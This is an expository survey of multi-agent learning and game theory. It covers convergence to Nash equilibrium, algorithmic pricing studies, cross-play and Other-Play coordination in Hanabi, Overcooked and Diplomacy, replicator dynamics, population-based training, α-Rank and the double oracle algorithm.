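AWESOME (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) converges to a Nash equilibrium in self-play in every finite repeated game, and it learns a best response to opponents whose strategies stop changing. Each player computes an equilibrium in advance and plays its part. After each block of rounds, it checks whether everyone's action frequencies, including its own, fit that equilibrium. If they don't, it picks a random action and then adapts to the others for as long as their play looks stable. If their play changes, it discards what it has learned and restarts. The blocks get longer and the checks stricter over time, so false alarms become rarer.

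This works because the algorithm starts with an equilibrium already computed. The players must know the whole game, solve the hard problem of finding an equilibrium, and all find the same one. The guarantee is useful against unknown opponents, but it isn't evidence that learning can find an equilibrium.

Yongacoglu, Arslan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* that, from every starting point in every finite game, a "satisficing path" leads to equilibrium in at most as many steps as there are players. At each step of such a path, players who are already best-responding must keep their strategies, while the others may switch to any strategy.

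In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, suppose player 1 plays rock and player 2 plays paper. Player 2 is best-responding and must keep its strategy. Player 1 switches to paper, which turns the loss into a tie. Now neither player is best-responding, because scissors would beat paper, so both may change, and they jump to the equilibrium, in which each plays all three moves with equal probability. The general proof works similarly, by increasing the number of players who are not best-responding until the path can jump to an equilibrium.

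The mathematician who constructs the path already knows the equilibrium when choosing that jump. A learning algorithm would have to find the equilibrium, which is the PPAD-complete problem again. Yongacoglu and colleagues therefore describe their theorem as an existence result. The theorem suggests that dissatisfied players should sometimes try worse strategies to break cycles, but random experiments may take a very long time to find the right jump.

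### Pricing algorithms

Competition between firms is a natural test, since both firms gain from high prices but each gains from undercutting the other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated firms that set prices by Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each action in each situation. Two firms simultaneously chose from 15 prices in every period. Each saw only the previous period's two prices, so there were 225 possible situations. The firms mostly chose the price with the highest estimate and experimented less over time.

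With a production cost of 1, the one-period equilibrium price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. The algorithms learned to charge well above 1.47, and their profits were about 85% of the way from the one-period equilibrium level to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues found similar behaviour with unequal costs and with more firms.

High prices can be a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, because the firms can react to each other's past prices and undercutting may provoke a costly response. Testing for equilibrium therefore means checking whether each firm's whole strategy is a best response to the other's, rather than looking at prices alone. In about half of the runs, each firm's strategy was a best response along the path of prices that the firms had settled on, but it was rarely a best response in every situation that a deviation could lead to.

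Calvano and colleagues also forced one firm to undercut for a single period. The rival cut its price, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The researchers interpreted this as punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the pattern in 1,024 newly trained pairs, whose average price was about 1.78. They froze the strategies and computed the exact best response to each. The one-period undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but in 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs at least one firm could gain by some other deviation. The best deviation raised profit by 17.5% on average.

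The earlier figure of about half rests on a different measure, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute it. They also trained their learners differently, with a fixed number of steps and regular restarts. Still, their result is strong evidence that prices can be stable even when there are profitable deviations that neither learner has found. They also doubt the punishment interpretation, because when they forced one firm to raise its price, the rival usually cut its own price, just as it did after an undercut.

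Deep reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily lower prices. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that agents with neural networks learned collusive strategies faster than Q-learning agents in some runs, and began to raise prices as soon as they could.

The high prices also depended on agents playing the partners they had trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen agents from separate training runs, the average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way between the one-period equilibrium price and the monopoly price.

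## Why do separately trained agents learn conventions that do not match?

The pricing agents that stopped colluding with unfamiliar partners were not in equilibrium to begin with, but agents can also fail with new partners after training reaches an exact equilibrium. Many games have several equilibria, and the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the random draws during training, can determine which one a run reaches.

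*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) treats a convention as one of several equilibria, and calls two conventions incompatible if players who follow different ones are not in equilibrium, as when one driver keeps left and another keeps right. In one of its experiments, ten agents drove around a grid, earning 1 for each goal they reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and an agent placed in a group with the opposite convention earned less.

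The number of conventions can be much larger. In another of their games, a speaker has 20 symbols for telling a listener which of three landmarks to approach. If each landmark gets a different symbol, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible languages, so two separate runs will almost never learn the same one. Sharing weights within a run doesn't help, because the other run has different weights.

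Researchers measure this problem with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Suppose run A produces policies $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the two seats in a game, run B produces $b_1$ and $b_2$, and $J$ is the expected shared payoff. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score as

$$\mathrm{XP}(A,B)=\tfrac12\big(J(a_1,b_2)+J(b_1,a_2)\big).$$

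Run A's self-play score is $J(a_1,a_2)$. If average self-play is much higher than average cross-play, the agents depend on conventions that they share only with their training partners. A small gap doesn't by itself mean that the agents play well, because agents that always score zero also have no gap.

### Nine good levers and a worse one

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem using a game with ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each pull one lever. If they pull the same one, they receive its payoff, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing.

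In a game with ten levers, two players each pull one and score only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Matching on any lever is an exact Nash equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone gets 0. Self-play that maximises the joint payoff settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1. Nothing in the game distinguishes these nine, so two independent runs choose the same one with probability 1/9. Each run scores 1 with itself, but agents from different runs average only 0.11 when paired in cross-play. They would get 0.9 every time if both pulled the tenth lever, which is the only one that players can single out without prior agreement.

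Other-Play, the algorithm that Hu and colleagues propose, finds the 0.9 lever by preventing agents from relying on arbitrary labels. It needs a list $\Phi$ of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling states, observations and actions that leave the game unchanged. Here these are the reorderings of the nine equal levers. At the start of each training game, every agent gets its own random relabelling, then sees and acts in the relabelled game. Training maximises

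$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2)),$$

where $\phi(\pi_2)$ is the partner's policy after relabelling. The formula relabels only one player because relabelling both in the same way changes nothing.

Suppose both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability $q$. When they both pull one of the other nine, the random relabelling makes them match one time in nine, whatever rule they use to choose. The expected payoff is therefore

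$$0.9q^2+\frac{(1-q)^2}{9},$$

which is 0.11 at $q=0$ and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at $q=1$. In an experiment with 30 seeds, Other-Play agents did coordinate on the 0.9 lever, both with their training partners and in cross-play.

Hu and colleagues also proved that Other-Play is an equilibrium between training algorithms. If one developer uses it, the other can't do better with a different algorithm, and no other equilibrium of this kind gives a higher expected reward. The proof assumes that algorithms have no access to labels, so they must be equally likely to produce every relabelled version of a policy. People can see labels, so two of them might coordinate by both pulling the leftmost lever.

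### Hanabi

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. They must play cards of five colours in order, for a maximum score of 25, and can give a limited number of hints, each identifying all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank. Good teams give hints extra meanings, such as "play your newest card". When *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) mixed agents from separate training runs, the mixed teams scored only slightly more than zero.

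Hu and colleagues applied Other-Play to Hanabi by shuffling the colours separately for each player. They trained 12 agents per method, with three seeds for each of four network designs. Their base method was the Simplified Action Decoder, then the best-performing learning algorithm for Hanabi. In some versions, the agents were also trained to predict whether each of their cards was playable.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
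|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Base method, Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Base method, card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Base method, card prediction, Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they can't be used to predict the differences in cross-play. Under the base method, one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Shuffling the colours eliminates conventions that depend on a particular colour, but not a rule like "any colour hint means play your fifth card", which one Other-Play agent learned. That rule and the same rule with a different card both treat all colours alike, so Other-Play doesn't favour either.

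Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their seed, so high cross-play scores between similar agents don't show that an agent can play with people.

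### Learning the local convention

If an agent is going to join an existing group, a little data on the group's behaviour can tell it which convention to learn. Lerer and Peysakhovich add an imitation term to self-play, so each agent maximises

$$\text{expected reward}+\lambda\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\ln\pi(a\mid s),$$

where $D$ is a small set of observed situations $s$ and the actions $a$ that the group took in them. The second term rewards the policy $\pi$ for making those actions likely, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

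In the driving game, 20 observations were enough for agents trained with both self-play and imitation to learn which side of the road to drive on. Imitation alone failed with so little data because the agents also had to learn how to drive from those observations. With the combined method, agents learn to drive through self-play and need the data only to choose between two equilibria.

Observations of an existing group can also lead agents to an equilibrium that self-play rarely finds. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in a version of the Stag Hunt, where agents can gather plants for 1 point each or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt together, because hunting earns no points while the partner is still gathering plants. Agents given a moderate number of observations of successful hunters often learned to hunt. Lerer and Peysakhovich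 assume that the existing group is playing some equilibrium, which may not be true of people.

### Cooking with people

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why human mistakes matter more in cooperation than in two-player zero-sum games. An agent may choose a plan worth 8 points if its partner plays perfectly, but get 1 point when the partner makes a mistake.

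One experiment used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points for every soup they deliver. It compared agents trained by self-play or in a population with agents trained with a model that imitated human players. In tests with 60 people, the agents trained with the human model did best in three of five kitchens and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two. The self-play agents were inflexible. In one kitchen, they used only one of two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they kept walking in one direction and colliding with people until the person gave way.

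These results don't show whether agents need human data or just more varied partners. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, but later work supports it. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, and save each one untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained.
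2. Train a new agent to do as well as possible with all 96 saved partners, which no longer change.

In a study with 114 people, this agent delivered more soups than agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a human model, and people preferred it as a partner. The agent learns a response to its training partners, but they never learn a response to it, so it is not in equilibrium with them.

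Mismatched conventions are only part of the problem. An agent trained only with experts also hasn't learned how to act when its partner is slow or stands still. When Strouse and colleagues left the untrained and half-trained partners out of training, deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a simulated human and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner, even though the 32 fully trained partners could still follow many different conventions.

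Varying the training partners' random seeds and skill also doesn't give them different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a Fictitious Co-Play agent working with a person who wanted to cook only tomato soup. The agent kept adding onions, which made the soups worthless.

### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players write orders for their units and reveal them simultaneously. Attacks often need support from another unit, sometimes another player's, and the supporting order must name the exact move it supports. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to guess what their allies will do.

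*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human data. In a two-player version of the game, its skill carried over to human opponents, and it averaged 78% against top players over 26 games, after a correction for luck. It was still far from equilibrium, since an exploiter won 86% of games against its strongest version.

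That skill did not carry over to the seven-player game. One agent played against six copies of another, so an agent as good as the rest would score about 14.3%. SearchBot, one of the opponents, combines search with networks trained on human games.

| Single agent | Six other players | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
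| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

A difference in strength can't explain these results, because the stronger agent should have scored above 14.3% when it was the outsider. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the runs probably reached different equilibria, although they did not measure how close the seven-player agents were to any equilibrium. Although the seven-player game is zero-sum, its equilibria need not be interchangeable, because it has more than two players.

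In 2022, an overlapping team used regularisation to keep self-play close to human conventions. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gave each player the objective

$$u_i(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\|\tau_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the player's expected payoff, $\pi_i$ its policy, and $\tau_i$ a policy trained to imitate people. In magnetic mirror descent, the bias from such a penalty is an unwanted side effect. In Diplomacy, it is useful because it favours equilibria that resemble human play.

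In the driving game from the first section, suppose people keep left 90% of the time and the penalty has a weight of $\lambda=10$. The regularised game then has a single equilibrium, in which both drivers keep left about 96% of the time. With $\lambda=1$, there is also an equilibrium in which both almost always keep right. A weak penalty can therefore leave the wrong convention in place, depending on where training starts.

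Diplodocus assumes that the other players range from very human-like to nearly unconstrained, but it applies only a small penalty when its own moves depart from human play. It therefore learns to play well with people instead of only imitating them. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one AI agent and six humans. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, while DORA averaged 13%, slightly less than an equal share.

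With 50 games per agent, the standard errors are three to four percentage points. That is small enough to separate Diplodocus from DORA, but not to clearly separate it from an agent trained to beat imitations of human players, which averaged 23%. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that the results don't prove Diplodocus is better than the best human players. Even when self-play started from a human-like policy, the agents' moves became less human as training went on without the penalty.

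### How far the gap has closed

Developers can now make the gap between self-play and cross-play small, or even zero, for agents trained with the same method. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) studies a bonus for random play, equivalent to a penalty for departing from the uniform policy. It proves that, with a large enough bonus, policy gradient on a table of probabilities converges to the same policy from every starting point in any cooperative game, which makes the agents fully compatible. The extra randomness lowers their scores, but having them take their most probable action after training often makes up for this. In Hanabi, this approach set a new record for cross-play between seeds.

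But compatibility doesn't guarantee a good score. In the lever game, a very large bonus makes players choose almost uniformly, so they match about one time in ten. They choose the 0.9 lever slightly less often than the others because it pays less. If they then take their most probable action, they again choose among nine equal levers.

Developers who agree on an algorithm may still write different code for it. Wolski and colleagues used 11 versions of the Other-Play code to train agents in Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions, so the differences in code hardly mattered. Independent teams might differ more, because one team wrote all 11 versions and discarded another 11 whose agents did badly in self-play.

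In some environments, the gap barely appears. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained driving agents by self-play with five seeds and found that they did about as well with agents from other runs as with their own training partners. This may be because real roads leave fewer conventions open than an empty grid does. When nothing in a game distinguishes equally good choices, agents can sometimes settle on one during play. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lets agents see what their partner is attending to, which works only if the partner's attention is visible. It reports better coordination than competing methods in a card game, a foraging task and a newer version of Overcooked.

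Coordination with people remains harder. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports a new best result in Hanabi self-play, but such scores don't measure how well an agent plays with strangers. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tests Hanabi agents with partners trained to imitate people. Based on the results, the organisers called for techniques that make better use of limited human data. They also say that only games with real people can fully validate these tests. In Overcooked, training with a human model gave agents a smaller advantage with real people than with simulated ones, possibly because real people learned to work around the habits of agents trained without such a model.

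## Does selection in a population lead to Nash play?

A population can improve even if none of its members learns anything, as long as successful agents multiply and unsuccessful ones disappear. Nash suggested in his doctoral thesis that this kind of process could explain equilibrium without rational players. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) point out in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* that the idea appears in none of his other publications.

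Nash's "mass-action" interpretation of equilibrium assumes one large population for each position in the game, such as White and Black in chess. Each game is played by one member drawn at random from each population. The members don't need to understand the game or reason about each other, but they learn from experience how well each pure strategy does. If 30% of a population always plays rock, its opponents face the same odds as against a single player who plays rock with probability 0.3. The mix of strategies in the population is therefore equivalent to a mixed strategy, although no member randomises. Nash argued that experienced members will use only the strategies that do best, which makes the populations' average play an equilibrium.

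His argument assumes that strategy frequencies are stable. It identifies the states in which experienced populations can stay, but it doesn't show that populations will reach them.

### The replicator equation

The standard model of how they might get there is the replicator dynamics, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. In its simplest form, a single population plays a symmetric game. Let $x_i$ be the share of members who use strategy $i$, and let $A_{ij}$ be the payoff of strategy $i$ against strategy $j$. Then

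$$\dot x_i = x_i\big[(Ax)_i - x^{\top}Ax\big].$$

Here $(Ax)_i$ is strategy $i$'s average payoff against a random member of the population, and $x^{\top}Ax$ is the average payoff across the population. A strategy's share grows if its payoff is above that average and shrinks if it is below.

In biology, payoffs stand for numbers of offspring, but imitation leads to the same equation. Suppose members occasionally compare themselves with a random other member and, if the other earns more, copy its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Strategy $i$ then gains members from strategy $j$ at a net rate proportional to $x_ix_j$ times $i$'s payoff minus $j$'s. Summing over $j$ gives the replicator equation, apart from a constant factor. Multiplicative weights in continuous time also follows this equation, with a learner's probabilities in place of population shares.

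In the Hawk-Dove game from the section on shared weights, let $p$ be the share of members who always yield. The equation becomes

$$\dot p = p(1-p)(9-10p),$$

so $p$ rises when it is below 0.9 and falls when it is above. If both types are present at the start, the population ends up with 90% who always yield and 10% who always fight, which matches the game's symmetric equilibrium.

### What the folk theorem guarantees

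*Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) lists four links between the replicator equation and Nash equilibrium, known together as the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. In a single population, a Nash equilibrium is a population state that is a best response to itself.

- Every equilibrium is a rest point, a state in which no share changes. All the strategies in use earn the same, so none is above average. The converse fails because a population that only plays rock is also at rest. Paper would do better, but there is no paper to multiply.
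- A strict equilibrium, in which any deviation costs the deviator something, attracts every population that starts close enough. Other strategies earn strictly less there, and they still do when a few members use them, so they die out. The converse fails in Hawk-Dove, where the 90–10 state attracts the population but isn't strict, because yielding and fighting earn the same.
- If a population starts with every strategy present and converges, it converges to an equilibrium. Otherwise some strategy would earn more than average at the limit and also close to it, so its share would keep growing and the population could not be converging there.
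- Every stable rest point is an equilibrium, where "stable" means that a population that starts nearby stays nearby. At any other rest point, some missing strategy would earn more than average, and a few members using it would multiply.

The converses of the last two statements also fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives an example with two strategies, A and B. Two players who both choose A get 2 each, and otherwise both get 1. "Everyone plays B" is an equilibrium, since a lone A player also gets 1. But A players earn more when they meet each other, so A takes over in any population that starts with both strategies.

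The theorem requires every strategy to be present in the population, because imitation can't bring back a strategy that nobody uses. At the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues recorded, the economist Jörgen Weibull contrasted imitation with "innovative" adaptation, in which some better-than-average strategy gains members even if nobody used it before. Under innovative adaptation, every rest point is an equilibrium. One example is a continuous version of the rule in Nash's existence proof. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that this version converges to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. But unlike imitators, members who adapt this way have to know what unused strategies would earn.

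### Three fates of rock-paper-scissors

None of the four statements implies that a population converges. In rock-paper-scissors where a win scores $w$, a loss scores $-l$ and a tie scores 0, whether the population converges depends on whether $w$ or $l$ is larger.

Let $V=x_1x_2x_3$ be the product of the three shares. It is 1/27 when the shares are equal, which is its maximum, and 0 when any strategy is extinct. The growth rate of $V$ is the sum of the three strategies' growth rates, so the replicator equation gives

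$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln V=(w-l)\big[1-3(x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_3x_1)\big].$$

The first term is there because every member of the population is an opponent that one strategy beats and another loses to. The second is three times the average payoff, since every meeting of two different strategies produces one win and one loss. The square bracket is zero when the shares are equal and positive everywhere else, so only the sign of $w-l$ matters:

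- If $w>l$, $V$ rises until the shares are equal, and the population spirals in to the equilibrium.
- If $w=l$, as in the ordinary game, $V$ never changes, and the population circles the equilibrium forever.
- If $w<l$, $V$ falls towards zero and the population spirals outwards. It becomes almost all rock, then almost all paper, then almost all scissors, and each phase lasts longer than the one before.

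In the third case, Hofbauer and Sigmund report that even the time averages keep moving around a triangle instead of converging to the equilibrium at its centre. The equal mix is the game's only equilibrium in all three cases, so you can't distinguish the cases by calculating the equilibrium alone.

### Resisting invasion

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price asked in 1973 which strategies a population can keep when a few mutants appear. Write $u(x,y)$ for the payoff to a player who uses $x$ against $y$. A strategy $s$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy $m$, either

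$$u(s,s)>u(m,s),$$

or the two sides are equal and

$$u(s,m)>u(m,m).$$

While mutants are rare, almost everyone they meet plays $s$, so the first comparison determines whether they spread. If that comparison is a tie, $s$ must do better than the mutant strategy in the rare meetings with mutants. Every strict equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, and every evolutionarily stable strategy is an equilibrium strategy.

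In Hawk-Dove, yielding with probability 0.9 passes the test. A mutant that always fights averages −0.1 against the incumbents, the same as they average against each other. Against another such mutant it gets −10, while an incumbent averages −1.9 against the mutant. In rock-paper-scissors, the equal mix is evolutionarily stable only if $w>l$. The ordinary game, where $w=l$, has no evolutionarily stable strategy, because rock players score 0 against each other and the equal mix also averages 0 against them.

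An evolutionarily stable strategy attracts nearby populations under the replicator dynamics, but so do some states that are not evolutionarily stable.

### Two populations

When each player has a separate population, as in Nash's own account, no mixed equilibrium attracts all nearby starting points. Hofbauer and Sigmund explain that, after an adjustment for speed, the two-population equations preserve volume wherever all strategies are present. A small cloud of starting points may stretch and bend, but its volume stays the same, so it can't shrink to a point as it would near an attracting equilibrium. The same argument covers mixed equilibria that leave some strategies unused, because it applies to the smaller game without those strategies.

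As a result, an equilibrium attracts two populations only if it is strict. A strict equilibrium is always pure, because a player who mixes two actions must be indifferent between them and could switch to either without lowering its payoff.

In Hawk-Dove with two populations, if slightly more than 90% of population 2 yields, fighting has a higher payoff than yielding in population 1, so fighters multiply there. That makes yielding even better in population 2, and the gap widens until one population always fights and the other always yields. A single population could not split this way, just as two players with shared weights could not take different roles.

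The outcome of Shapley's game also depends on the number of populations. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1, so $w=2$ and $l=-1$. With these payoffs, a single population spirals in to the equal mix, but two separate populations can't be drawn to it. In matching pennies, two populations circle the equilibrium forever, as two multiplicative-weights learners do in continuous time.

A different adjustment rule may help in a particular game, but no reasonable rule leads to equilibrium in every game. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe a result that covers any rule that varies continuously with the payoffs and always moves the population towards a better reply to its current state. For each such rule, there are games with a single equilibrium that the population never reaches from a whole region of starting points.

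### A single learner as a population

Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed in 1997 that a simple form of reinforcement learning also follows the replicator equation. After playing an action and receiving a payoff $r$ between 0 and 1, the learner moves its probabilities a fraction $\eta r$ of the way towards always playing that action. With $\eta=0.1$, a learner who plays heads with probability 0.5 and earns 1 from it will play heads with probability 0.55 next time.

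Let $x_i$ be the probability of action $i$ and $r_i$ its expected payoff. With probability $x_i$ the learner plays $i$, and $x_i$ then rises by $\eta r_i(1-x_i)$ on average. With probability $x_j$ it plays some other action $j$, and $x_i$ falls by $\eta r_jx_i$. The expected change is therefore

$$\eta\,x_i\Big(r_i-\sum_j x_jr_j\Big),$$

which is the replicator equation multiplied by the step size. With small enough steps, luck averages out, and the learner stays close to the replicator path for any fixed length of time.

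Two such learners correspond to two populations, so no mixed equilibrium attracts them either. The approximation can also fail in the long run. If every action earns a positive reward, each play of heads makes heads more likely, and a learner may by chance play heads so often that it never tries tails again.

Deep reinforcement learning follows the replicator equation only loosely. A typical network computes a score for each action and converts them into probabilities. An ordinary policy gradient changes a score in proportion to how often the policy already plays that action, so a good but rare action spreads more slowly than the equation implies.

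### Population-based training

Population-based training looks like an engineered version of this selection process. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki et al., 2018) trained 30 agents together on Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to seize each other's flags. Each agent learned by reinforcement from games with teammates and opponents drawn from the population, with a preference for agents of similar skill. On a slower timescale, mutated copies of agents that won more often replaced agents that won less often. The mutations changed settings such as the learning rate and the internal rewards that agents received for events like capturing a flag.

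The agents became stronger than the strong human players they were tested against. In a separate test, two professional games testers who could talk to each other won 25% of games against a fixed pair of agents after 12 hours of practice. An equilibrium team in a symmetric zero-sum contest should win at least half the time, counting a draw as half a win, so the agents did better against the testers than equilibrium play guarantees. But two people with 12 hours of practice may be far from a best response.

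The folk theorem gives little reason to expect equilibrium, because population-based training breaks most of its assumptions. The theorem assumes a fixed list of strategies in which only their shares of the population change. In Capture the Flag, each agent was its own strategy and kept learning between rounds of selection. Copying an agent doubled its policy's share of the population, but only until the two copies learned different things.

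The mutations changed agents' internal rewards and hyperparameters (the settings of the learning algorithm) rather than changing their policies directly. Jaderberg and colleagues describe this slower process as a "meta-game". If it reached an equilibrium, no agent could win more by changing its internal rewards or hyperparameters. But there might still be a policy that would beat every agent and that no agent could learn with the rewards and hyperparameters available.

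Population size also affects whether selection leads to Nash play. *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* notes that evolutionary stability and the replicator dynamics assume an infinite population. In a population of 30, the smallest nonzero share a strategy can have is 3.3%, so a strategy with a 1% share at equilibrium is either missing or too common. Small populations can also lose a useful strategy by chance, and copying can't restore it.

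Replacing the worst agents with copies of the best makes such losses more likely. Suppose a population of ten consists of five rock players, three paper players and two scissors players. Against this mix, paper averages 0.3, rock −0.1 and scissors −0.2. If the developer replaces the worst strategy with copies of the best, both scissors players become paper players. Rock is now the worst, so the next round leaves ten paper players, with an exploitability of 1. Under the replicator equation, scissors would have become rarer for a while and then recovered once paper was common, but here it disappeared before that could happen. Further learning might rediscover it, and developers can keep old agents as opponents, as league training does.

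Finally, win rates in the pool may not measure the payoffs that the theorem assumes. The replicator equation uses a strategy's average payoff against random members of the population, whereas matchmaking by skill gives each agent a different set of opponents. Selection that isn't proportional to payoffs can also preserve strategies that the replicator dynamics would eliminate. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe imitation rules under which a strategy can survive even though another strategy earns more against every possible population.

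Population-based training may still be an excellent way to find good settings and keep opponents varied. Jaderberg and colleagues justify it on those grounds and don't claim that it finds an equilibrium.

### Giving up Nash as the target

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, propose to stop asking whether evolution reaches a Nash equilibrium and to measure where it spends its time instead. They object that equilibria are hard to compute in general-sum games, that there may be several, and that learning and selection often don't converge to any of them. Their method ranks a given set of trained agents:

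1. Play the agents against each other and record the payoffs in a table.
2. Imagine a population of $m$ individuals for each player position, all using the same agent. Very rarely, one individual switches to a random other agent. Individuals then copy each other, with a preference for higher payoffs, until the newcomer has either taken over its population or died out.
3. For every possible switch, calculate the probability of a takeover.
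4. Use these probabilities to work out how much time the populations spend with each combination of agents in the long run, and rank the agents accordingly.

If the newcomer's payoff exceeds the incumbent's by $\Delta$, it takes over with probability

$$\rho=\frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly individuals prefer higher payoffs. If $\Delta=0$, the probability is $1/m$. For rock-paper-scissors, Omidshafiei and colleagues use a single population with $m=50$ and $\alpha=0.1$. A paper player among rock players earns 1 while they earn −1 against it, so $\Delta=2$, and paper takes over with a probability of 18%. A newcomer with no advantage would manage it 2% of the time, and a rock player among paper players about once in 100,000 attempts. The population therefore cycles from rock to paper to scissors and spends a third of its time on each.

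As $\alpha$ grows, switches that hurt the player who makes them become practically impossible. The remaining switches never lead out of some groups of strategy combinations. Omidshafiei and colleagues call the random movement within such a group a Markov-Conley chain and propose it as an alternative to Nash equilibrium. A group with only one combination is a pure Nash equilibrium. A larger group is a cycle or a more complicated pattern of switches, which they treat as a legitimate outcome of evolution instead of a failure to converge.

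There can be several such groups, so the method uses a large but finite $\alpha$, which leaves a small chance of moving between them and gives a single ranking. *α-Rank-Collections* (2022) explains that in practice people look for the largest $\alpha$ at which the computer can still represent these chances. In the rock-paper-scissors example, $\alpha=10$ would already be too large, because a harmful takeover would have a probability of about $e^{-980}$, which rounds to zero in standard floating-point arithmetic.

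The method's computing time grows polynomially with the number of combinations of agents, but that number grows exponentially with the number of players. If each of ten players can choose from ten agents, there are ten billion combinations. *α^α-Rank* (2019) examines the claim that the method is tractable and proposes an approximation for larger problems.

A unique ranking also doesn't settle which equilibrium to play. In the driving game, α-Rank assigns half of the time each to "both keep left" and "both keep right". That fairly describes what evolution might produce, but it doesn't help a driver choose a side.

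Omidshafiei and colleagues call their approach "descriptive rather than prescriptive", and the difference matters even in two-player zero-sum games. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, rock's win over scissors is worth 10 points and the other two wins are worth 1. In equilibrium, players choose paper 10 times out of 12, and rock and scissors once each. With a large $\alpha$, α-Rank still gives each strategy a weight of one third, because it depends on which strategy beats which and hardly at all on by how much. A player who used those weights as a mixed strategy would lose an average of 3 points per game to an opponent who always played rock.

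## Does training against a pool of opponents reach equilibrium?

A small population can permanently lose a useful strategy when copies of its best members replace its worst. If developers instead keep every policy they train, they can work out at each stage which mixture of old policies the next one should learn to beat. In finite two-player zero-sum games, this procedure provably ends at an equilibrium if every new policy is an exact best response to that mixture.

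### Double oracle

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, published the procedure as the double oracle algorithm. Their example was a robot that has to reach a goal while an opponent's hidden sensors watch parts of the room. An oracle, in this usage, is any method that returns a best response. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Give each player a pool that contains one arbitrary pure strategy.
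2. Compute an equilibrium $(x,y)$ of the restricted game, in which players may mix only the strategies in their pools.
3. Search the full game for player 1's best response $r$ to $y$ and player 2's best response $c$ to $x$.
4. If both are already in the pools, stop. Otherwise add them and go back to step 2.

Step 3 also measures exploitability, which is $\tfrac12\big(u(r,y)-u(x,c)\big)$ by the definition in the first section.

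The algorithm can only stop at an equilibrium. It stops when both best responses are already in the pools. Nothing in player 1's pool earns more than $u(x,y)$ against $y$, because $(x,y)$ is an equilibrium of the restricted game. The best response $r$ is in that pool, so $u(r,y)=u(x,y)$. The same argument for player 2 gives $u(x,c)=u(x,y)$, so exploitability is zero.

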